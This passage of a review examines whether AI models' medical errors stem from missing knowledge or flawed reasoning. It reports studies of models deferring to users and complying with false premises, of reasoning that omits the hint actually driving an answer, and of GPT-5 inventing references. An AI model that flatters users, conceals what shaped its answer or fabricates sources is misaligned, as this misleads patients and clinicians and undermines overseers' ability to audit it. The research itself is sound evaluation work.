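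Steering adds no new knowledge, but the improvement on MedQA equals correcting about one in 15 of the model's errors, and the features may have helped with recall as much as with inference. Doubling the steering strength made the reasoning much longer without improving accuracy further. Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so their experiment can't explain o1's mistakes. They say future work should compare these features with random ones, and they note they haven't shown that amplifying a particular feature corrects a particular kind of error.

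### Errors that come from neither

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models nonsensical requests about 50 drugs, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol" (Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen). Their earlier work had shown that these models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nevertheless complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

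The models had the relevant fact and needed only a simple inference, that a drug can't be safer than itself. Under a strict definition, their false statements would therefore be reasoning failures. But a model that complies may just have written what the user asked for, without drawing a wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards helpfulness, which they think leads models to follow a request even when it conflicts with what they have learned.

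The effects of changing the prompt support this explanation. When the prompt said that the model could refuse, which added no medical information or help with logic, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests. When the prompt also told the model to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and correctly explained why. So some of the original failures may also have involved recall, if the models didn't retrieve the link between the drug names until they were prompted to.

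Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 such requests with suitable refusals. It then rejected all 100 test requests about cancer drugs outside the training set, up from 12 before, and gave the correct reason in 79 of them. It also refused requests that treated a writer and that writer's pseudonym as two people much more often. Training on drug names could hardly have taught it the pseudonyms, so it must have learned them earlier. However, the trained model also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests. All of these models are old, and current ones may comply less often.

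*RAudit* (2026) found that models sometimes replaced correct answers when someone pushed back, and did so more than ten times as often on questions about cause and effect as on mathematics. Thapa and colleagues ran a similar test, starting a model's answer with a hesitant wrong guess. The accuracy of MedReason-8B, a small medical model, fell from 50.4 to 24.4 percent, largely because it adopted the guess. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed.

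A model can have the relevant facts and reason correctly but still give a wrong answer because it defers to the user. More knowledge or better reasoning won't necessarily prevent such errors. If a study's only labels are "knowledge" and "reasoning", these errors will still fall under one of them, usually "reasoning".

### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

Liu and colleagues' categories and Wu and colleagues' Knowledge Index both depend on text that the model wrote. The same is true of any audit that infers the cause of an error from a model's explanation, such as the one behind Kim and colleagues' 64 to 72 percent. If the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, an auditor can mistake one cause for another. A model that lacks a fact may guess and then write a faulty argument for its guess, which the auditor would record as a reasoning failure. The auditor would record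 a knowledge gap if the model had already settled on a wrong answer and invented a fact to support it.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw reasoning of their reasoning models. An outside auditor of these models can read only a summary or an explanation the model gives on request.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should include the hint as a reason for the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that the reasoning did so in only 25 percent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

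*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open reasoning models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7 percent of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). How a developer trained a model affected this rate more than the model's size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most acknowledgments.

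These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical questions from MedQA, each with a hint stating which option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A model might reasonably treat a statement like "the correct answer is option B" as reliable information, so it isn't surprising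 that the models followed the hint. Their failure to mention it matters more for identifying the cause of an error, because a doctor who read the explanation would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that it came from the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on the evidence they cited. Each reasoning step had to quote a phrase from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. They interpret this as a sign that the answer didn't depend on most of the steps. But a doctor can often make a good diagnosis with one clue missing. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells, and a doctor could still recognise the disease without being told about the hair.

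They also report that hiding a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled correct ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, repeats a milder form of this claim as evidence that models make up their reasoning after answering. But the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 correct ones, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall when phrases were hidden.

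In a larger medical study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four benchmarks. They changed a clinical detail in each question, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B kept writing about the acute form. In 72.9 percent of cases across the 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

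That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer at least defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were usually right not to change their answers. A model can also process a detail, classify it as irrelevant and leave it out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they ran two other tests.

In one experiment, they damaged the written reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or changing a key word, and then let the model continue. Accuracy changed by less than two points in 12 of the 14 models. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have worked out the answer again. In the other experiment, they told nine of the open models to answer without written reasoning, and the typical model did about as well. That result seems to depend on the prompt or the questions. Xu and colleagues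 found that written reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12 points, whereas Thapa and colleagues found that it raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy by 7 points.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. They point out that this is a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful. A doctor who recognises a disease at a glance and then lists the signs may describe the grounds for the diagnosis accurately, even though writing the list played no part in reaching it. Decorative reasoning is a problem for an auditor mainly because an error in it may be unrelated to the error in the answer.

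In mathematics, written reasoning seems to matter more, though not all of it does. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and others in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal effect on the answer. The researchers Quanta interviewed accept that findings about open models, especially small ones, may not hold for the newest commercial models. Most of the medical evidence also comes from small or superseded models.

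### Right answers with flawed reasoning

An auditor who finds a flaw in the reasoning behind a wrong answer cannot safely assume that it caused the error, because correct answers often come with flawed reasoning too. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. By its standard, 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts.

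The problem is smaller but still present in a stronger model. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in the reasoning of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model got 80 percent of the answers right. These are the average numbers of defects per attempt:

| Final answer | All defects | Fatal defects |
|---|---|---|
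| Correct | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Fatal defects were about 14 times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, so reading the reasoning provides information about what went wrong. But minor defects are common enough in correct answers that finding one in a wrong answer is only weak evidence of the cause. Hard problems may also produce more defects and more wrong answers without the defects causing the wrong answers.

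Medical audits rarely make this comparison. Liu and colleagues coded only wrong answers, and they acknowledge that their categories miss cases in which bad reasoning happened to produce the right answer. The doctor in Liévin and colleagues' early study also read correct answers and found knowledge errors in a few. Conversely, *RAudit* found 51 cases in which models laid out their variables and argued coherently but reached the same biased conclusion whatever the researchers tried. An auditor who looks for visible breaks in the logic would miss these cases.

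### Changing the reasoning to find the cause

A more direct method is to keep the model's reasoning up to a certain point, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and see how often the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this method, called resampling, to measure how much a sentence affects the outcome. Resampling works better than inserting or editing text by hand. *Thought Branches* reports that such edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions, perhaps because the model wouldn't have written that text itself. This may also be why damaging the model's reasoning had little effect in Xu and colleagues' study.

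The method can also reveal influences that a reader would miss. *Thought Branches* found that when a hint changed an answer without appearing in the reasoning, the hint had gradually shifted the text as the model wrote. The shift persisted after the researchers removed the hint. In such a case no single sentence contains the error, so an auditor who looks for one will find nothing or pick the wrong one.

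Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used resampling to study where reasoning first goes wrong. They split a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems into steps. The model had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and humans checked its judgments. More than 85 percent of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid came in the first 30 percent of the text. After the mistake, the model usually continued at length with steps that were sensible in themselves but built on it.

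The researchers then had the model continue several times from the last valid step. In just over 20 percent of the failed solutions, at least one new attempt reached the correct answer. The model was given no new facts, so in these cases it evidently already had what it needed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a bad choice at one step. To confirm that the step caused the failure, one would also need to know how often the model succeeds when it starts again from the beginning.

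The other failures, nearly 80 percent, are harder to interpret. The model may have lacked a theorem or technique, or it may have needed more attempts. So a success shows that the model had the necessary knowledge, but a model that fails may have had it too.

Zhu and colleagues also used their findings to build GUARD, a program for correcting errors as they happen. When the model becomes unusually uncertain about how to begin a step, GUARD tries three short continuations, one beginning with "Wait" and another with "Let me reconsider", and keeps the one the model is most certain about. Across eight benchmarks, this raised the small model's average score from 36.2 to 45.0 percent and that of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.8 to 71.3 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of specialised science, the small model gained 13 points but QwQ-32B lost almost 2. It's therefore unclear how much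 GUARD helps when a question depends on specialised facts, as medical questions often do.

Resampling could still help explain an error like o1's failure to connect IgA deficiency with vitamin E. A researcher would keep the reasoning up to the point where the model suspects the deficiency, then have the model continue from there many times. If coeliac disease comes up in some continuations, the model has probably stored its link to IgA deficiency and failed to recall it the first time. If it comes up in none, the researcher could add the link to the reasoning and have the model continue again. A correct answer would then suggest that the link was missing or hard to recall, while a wrong one would suggest a reasoning failure or another missing fact. Outsiders could do this with an open model, but not with o1, because they can't see or edit its raw reasoning.

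Even a careful experiment may find more than one cause for an error. If a model recalls a drug's side effects wrongly and also overlooks a symptom, correcting either mistake might be enough to produce the right answer. The error would then count as both a knowledge error and a reasoning error, and the two shares would add up to more than 100 percent.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and recommends testing it with experiments that change the question or the reasoning. Its medical example is Afolabi and colleagues' test, which hid quoted phrases and used only multiple-choice questions. The review says a comparable test is still missing for open questions, which are the kind doctors and patients mostly ask.

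## Whether more reasoning removes the errors

If most errors are reasoning failures, models that reason better should make fewer of them. Researchers can test this without interpreting a model's written reasoning, by comparing the answers of models that reason more with those of models that reason less.

Language models can reason. In 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. No model could have recalled these proofs from its training text, because nobody had published one.

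Mathematics is unusual, though, because a problem states everything that matters and software can check a proof step by step. A patient's history has gaps and irrelevant details, and no software can confirm the diagnosis. How reliably models reason about such cases remains uncertain.

### The mARC trap questions

People who have learned one way to solve a kind of problem often keep using it when it no longer works. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, a term Abraham Luchins used in 1942. Language models may be prone to it too, because they learn from text in which certain words are usually followed by certain conclusions.

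Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. Their Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (mARC) has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question suggests a familiar answer but contains something that makes that answer wrong.

One describes a lethargic 40-year-old with the invented "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain, eyes or limbs. He is on life support and takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a normal rhythm. The options are:

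- a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed
- an MRI scan to rule out a stroke
- another EEG
- taking more history
- giving plasma and vitamin K, which counteract warfarin

GPT-4o chose the plasma and vitamin K, on the grounds that the lethargy and abnormal EEG might indicate a brain bleed. The patient cannot have a brain bleed because he has no brain. The right answer is to take more history, since he may always have been lethargic.

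Other questions give a measurement that would be alarming in most people but not in the patient described. In one, a man has lived his whole life on a space station, and his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and a pressure of 75/59. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a powerful drug that raises blood pressure, when the right answer was to try to wake him. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, which ordinary exams seldom offer.

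In the first version of the study, from February 2025, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50 percent and o1 scored 48 percent, while five physicians averaged 66 percent. The peer-reviewed version, published that November, added DeepSeek-R1 at 52 percent and DeepSeek-V3 at 50 percent. R1 is the reasoning model built on V3, so the reasoning training seems to have made almost no difference here.

To keep gaps in knowledge from affecting the scores, the researchers used a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. They didn't test the models separately on the underlying facts, and at least one of the published errors involves a false fact. In that question, a four-year-old boy with broken legs was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. A nurse has measured a dangerously low blood pressure on the right arm.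 The expected answer was to start fluids, but o1 argued that the boy had no limb suitable for a cuff and recommended measuring again on his forehead, falsely stating that specialised paediatric cuffs exist for this. o1 was probably also wrong to dismiss the first reading, because a cuff normally goes around the upper arm, which this boy still has on his right side.

The physicians' low score could mean that the answer key is wrong. Most of the five physicians got the same 20 questions wrong. Over 15 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those questions and consistently wrong on eight. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. But if the key were wrong, a model that knew the right answer would also be marked wrong every time. The researchers have better evidence from inspecting the eight questions that both the model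 and most physicians missed, where they found no systematic flaws.

### The same traps a year later

In January 2026, largely the same group gave the 100 questions to newer models set to their highest reasoning effort. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75 percent, against the same physician average of 66 percent. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also did not differ significantly from the physicians. This is weak evidence that the models equaled physicians, because there were only five physicians and their true average could plausibly lie between 55 and 75 percent. The improvement over the 2025 models is much clearer.

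The newer models also did well on questions that people often get wrong. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude was consistently right on 11, consistently wrong on five and inconsistent on four. GPT-5.1 did not make the forehead error that o1 had made.

Claude still got a quarter of all the questions wrong. Shidara and colleagues don't sort the remaining errors by cause, but they report that some models, especially the smaller ones, were still overconfident. They recommend that models hand a case to a clinician when their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

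Better reasoning may not fully explain the higher scores. The questions went online in February 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training. Newer models also know more. But neither explanation fully accounts for why the reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

A newly written exam avoids the problem of leaked questions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers had six leading models from late 2025 write 50 difficult medical questions each. The six models scored between 86 and 92 percent on the resulting 300-question exam. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6 percent, while 94.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least three of the six models, a difference that could be due to chance.

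These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the same six models decided which questions to keep. At least four had to accept a question as logically sound and medically accurate, so the exam tended to exclude questions whose answers most of them disputed. The models differed much more in how well they wrote questions than in how well they answered them. The panel accepted 95 percent of the questions GPT-5.1 wrote but only 46 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Two of the faults it looked for were a wrong answer key and more than one defensible answer. A model can therefore do well on an exam and still often fail to write a question with exactly one right answer.

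### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same weakness with a simpler change. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. They reasoned that a model that works out the answer for itself should notice that it is missing and score as well as before, while one that mainly recognises familiar pairings of questions and answers should score lower.

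All six models' scores fell, even though the prompts asked every model to reason step by step:

| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
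| GPT-4o | No | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models lost the least, as the prediction says they should. R1's drop amounts to six questions.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that high exam scores may come from matching patterns, but people also do worse when the right answer is "none of the above." Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite classroom research in which students' average score fell from 61 to 42 percent on such questions. That 19-point drop is well within the range of the models' losses, so a drop of this size does not prove that a model is only matching patterns unless it proves the same about the students.

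The altered questions also differ from those in a normal medical exam, which usually ask for the best option, so a test-taker can find the answer by comparing the choices. Once the best option is removed, the next best may look good enough. Tam and colleagues cite a question asking what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option "an embryo" looks close enough to choose. They therefore left such questions out of their own test.

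When Tam and colleagues made "none of the above" the right answer to general exam questions, the scores of 28 models fell by 30 to 50 percent. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed.

Their training experiment suggests that much of the problem is habit. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. The version trained on pairs of right and wrong responses improved from 28.5 to 57.7 percent accuracy when "none" was right and stayed at about 63 percent on ordinary questions. But its accuracy fell from 64.1 to 54.7 percent when "none" was a wrong option, because it had become more willing to choose "none".

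Another test for pattern matching is to remove all the answer options, which should make a model that depends on recognising the right one do far worse. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* found only modest drops, from 86.4 to 80.9 percent for R1 and from 90.7 to 88.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and neither was statistically significant. These models could mostly produce the answer without seeing it listed. Bedi and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that models are bad at rejecting every option in a list than that they don't reason.

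### Newer models still choose from bad options

Models still had that weakness in 2026. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid, with a one-point penalty for a wrong choice. On the questions that each model had answered correctly every time in their original form, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4 percent.

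The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option in 31 percent of such cases when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and in 9 percent when it also warned that there might be no valid option. The warning adds no mathematical knowledge, so most of Gemini's errors seem to have come from assuming that one option must be right. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

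Outside mathematics, the rates were higher. On general-knowledge questions that it reliably got right, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42 percent of the time, although Kim and Jung caution that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested 11 models on questions whose answers the researchers had removed. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most careful model on every benchmark, answered 54 percent of the unanswerable questions in an expert-level medical set.

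Some of these errors may come from missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't know the right answer can't tell when it is missing from the options. The problem is especially clear in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used 194 questions about Arctic research findings. Eight models answered at high reasoning effort and were allowed to abstain. When the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, they abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average. The largest increases were about 11 points, for OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But Astra already abstained on 63 percent of the questions when the right answer was available, so it was evidently unsure about most of them.

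*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that accurate models often fail to abstain from medical questions when they are uncertain. An explicit option to abstain helped, while larger models and more elaborate prompts did little.

### Longer reasoning in the same model

Comparing an old model with a new one can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. On 209 questions about kidney disease, for example, GPT-5 scored 87.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 69.9 percent, according to *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, but it is also newer and was probably trained on more medical text.

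*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing two modes of one product. GPT-5.2 Instant answers quickly, while GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons for longer. Each mode went three times through 193 questions from a British exam for trainee physicians. Instant answered 94.8 percent correctly and Thinking 97.2 percent.

Thinking made 16 errors and Instant made 30, but they got almost the same number of questions wrong at least once, 11 for Thinking and 12 for Instant. Longer reasoning made the model more consistent but did not greatly reduce the number of questions it could get wrong.

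The kinds of error changed too. Two doctors who didn't know which mode had produced each answer assigned each error one main cause. Answers that misread or contradicted the question fell from nine with Instant to three with Thinking. Errors from overlooking a key detail and from settling on an answer too early fell from three each to none. Errors from a flawed chain of reasoning rose from one to three. In one question about how a drug disturbs the body's salts, Thinking identified the correct mechanism, rejected it as "too trivial" and looked for another.

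The reviewers put none of the 46 errors in their category for false medical facts, which seems to support the view that the remaining errors are failures of reasoning. But the reviewers worked from the model's explanations, which may not show why it chose an answer. They also classified 11 of the errors as "availability bias", meaning that the model chose a familiar diagnosis over a rarer one, which a model may do because it has too little knowledge of the rarer one.

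Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In the study that removed the answer options, DeepSeek R1 reasoned at greater length than Gemini 3 Pro but was less accurate. Some of its errors came from circular logic or overthinking, while most of Gemini's were clinically reasonable answers that didn't match the answer key.

*MediQAl*, a French exam benchmark, tests the prediction more specifically by separating questions that require several steps of reasoning from those that test recall or understanding. If reasoning models mainly fix reasoning failures, they should narrow the gap in scores between the two. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the gap was 5.5 points for ordinary models and 2.2 for reasoning models. On open-ended questions, it barely narrowed, from 7.8 points to 7.3. Open-ended questions are closer to what doctors ask. Models also do poorly when asked to list possible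 diagnoses.

### Reasoning models and false facts

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned. It may even lead to more false statements. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers, 59 percent compared with 47 percent. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Its higher hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that it knew less than o1. The explanation also fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers' tests reward guessing.

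Both models are now old. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer factual errors, mostly because they know more. Longer reasoning barely changed Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

At least one strong reasoning model still got references wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a postgraduate exam in orthopaedics, where it scored higher than the average senior trainee. Its explanations of correct answers were usually good, but it invented or misrepresented a third of the references it cited. This happened with both correct and incorrect answers. GPT-5 could evidently reason its way to an answer or recall it without being able to name a real paper that supported it.

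### Distracting and misleading details

Exam questions leave out most of the irrelevant information in a real consultation. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added ten medically irrelevant sentences to each of 512 diagnostic cases and asked nine models to name the diagnosis without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell the most, from 38.9 to 29.5 percent. Blank space of the same length had no such effect, so the content of the sentences must have distracted the model.

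Performance fell relatively little in larger models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. This would be expected if better reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant details, but these models were also much larger than Llama 3.1 8B.

False information is harder to resist. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a single false sentence to medical questions to support a wrong option. In one example, the sentence gave a false rule for treating melanoma, a skin cancer, as if it came from an authority. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent, and the models changed about half of the answers they had originally got right. False claims presented as coming from a guideline or other authority caused the most errors.

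More reasoning did not consistently protect models from error. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort scored highest on the original questions, at 83.5 percent, but changed 65 percent of its correct answers after reading the false sentence. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 81.3 percent on the original questions and changed 36 percent of its correct answers.

A doctor might defend some of these changed answers, because clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the original answer was still right in only 84 percent of the altered questions. The other errors aren't clearly reasoning failures either. The models had shown they could answer the question, but a model that accepts a false guideline can reason correctly from it and still recommend the wrong treatment. Longer reasoning will help only if it includes checking the guideline.

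The models did much better when they could compare false claims with a true one. When Zhou and colleagues included a true sentence supporting the right option and a false one supporting each wrong option, average accuracy returned to 70.5 percent.

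## Whether supplying the facts removes the errors

If missing knowledge causes most errors, a model should stop making them once it has the right document in the prompt. Many medical and legal products rely on this prediction. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When such a product still gives a wrong answer, either the search missed the document or the model misused it. To separate these causes, the cleanest experiments skip the search and give the model the right passage.

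### How retrieval works and where it fails

A legal research tool first turns the user's question into a search query. In some systems the model decides whether to search, and it may not search when it needs to. In *LRAS* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model searched in only 28.7 percent of the cases it got wrong. A query can also target the wrong issue. In one test from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but the tool found documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

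Next, the tool searches a collection of texts, usually divided into short passages. A keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. Other searches turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, which can match texts that use different words for the same thing. Either method can return a passage that resembles the query but doesn't answer it. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal cases, one tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, which is unrelated.

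The tool then adds the highest-ranked passages to the prompt. If it keeps five and the right one ranks sixth, the prompt won't include it. Keeping more passages makes the right one more likely to be included, but also adds irrelevant text. In law, a passage on the right subject can still be useless because it comes from another jurisdiction or from a decision that a later court overruled.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and its stored knowledge. It can overlook the relevant sentence, misread it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. It can also take missing information to mean that something didn't happen. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a model was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered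 that the company had raised nothing.

### Handing the model the right passage

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested models on medical cases that standard guidelines don't cover. They built 639 questions from published case reports, changing details such as the patient's age and other illnesses, and physicians checked every question. One question describes a woman with life-threatening bleeding from swollen veins around the rectum, for whom the usual treatments were unsafe. The expected answer is the treatment her doctors used, puncturing the vein directly through an opening in the pelvis.

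The models answered from stored knowledge alone, with reports that a search program had found, and with the report behind the question:

| Model | No report | Five reports found by search | Correct report supplied | Share of errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 76.7% | 86.5% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 74.0% | 84.4% | 32% |
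| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 32% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1% | 59.8% | 78.7% | 34% |

The last column is the error rate with the correct report divided by the error rate with no report. Supplying the report removed between 62 and 77 percent of the errors in each of the nine models tested. The search program included the correct report in its top five results for 82.9 percent of the questions, so imperfect search explains much of the difference between the third and fourth columns.

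These results support the missing-knowledge view, but they probably overstate it. The report contains the answer itself, so the model can often copy it without working anything out. It also shows the model which of several defensible treatments the question writer had in mind. GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the questions and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93 percent of the grades they checked.

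On questions that only require finding a value in a document, current models lose little accuracy as long as the search finds every page needed. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared models' scores when they received exactly the right pages of a long document and when they received three pages found by search. With the search results, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 2 to 4 points lower if every needed page was included, but 35 to 39 points lower if one was missing. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points even when it had every page it needed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20. In 87 percent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

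A retail system in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) did even better, answering 97 to 99 percent of questions correctly when the researchers supplied the evidence for every step.

Small models often can't use a passage even when it contains the answer. According to *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model given such a passage gave the exact answer to only 14.6 percent of the questions it hadn't known, or about 21 percent with more lenient marking. In most failures, its response had nothing to do with the passage.

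Giving a model more text can also lower its accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Their performance fell by 14 to 85 percent as the input grew, even though they could find all the relevant information in it. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the drop, but telling the model to recite the evidence first reduced it. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect in MedGemma, whose accuracy fell from 62 to 51 percent when a keyword search gave it five reports instead of three.

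A model can therefore fail to use a fact in its prompt, much as it can fail to recall one it has stored. Writing the fact down helps in both cases, which suggests that some errors models make when they have the evidence are closer to recall failures than to bad reasoning.

### Retrieval in medicine

Real systems have to find the evidence themselves. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of this process, making 80,482 judgments. The study covered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, with a list of 1,924 facts that adequate answers would have to include. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the top 16 passages from a widely used medical search program.

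Only 21.8 percent of the passages contained any of the required facts. For 31 percent of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

The models also chose badly among the passages they received. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama about a quarter, and more than half of the retrieved passages they cited were irrelevant. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that dose, but the study hadn't looked at which dose was safe.

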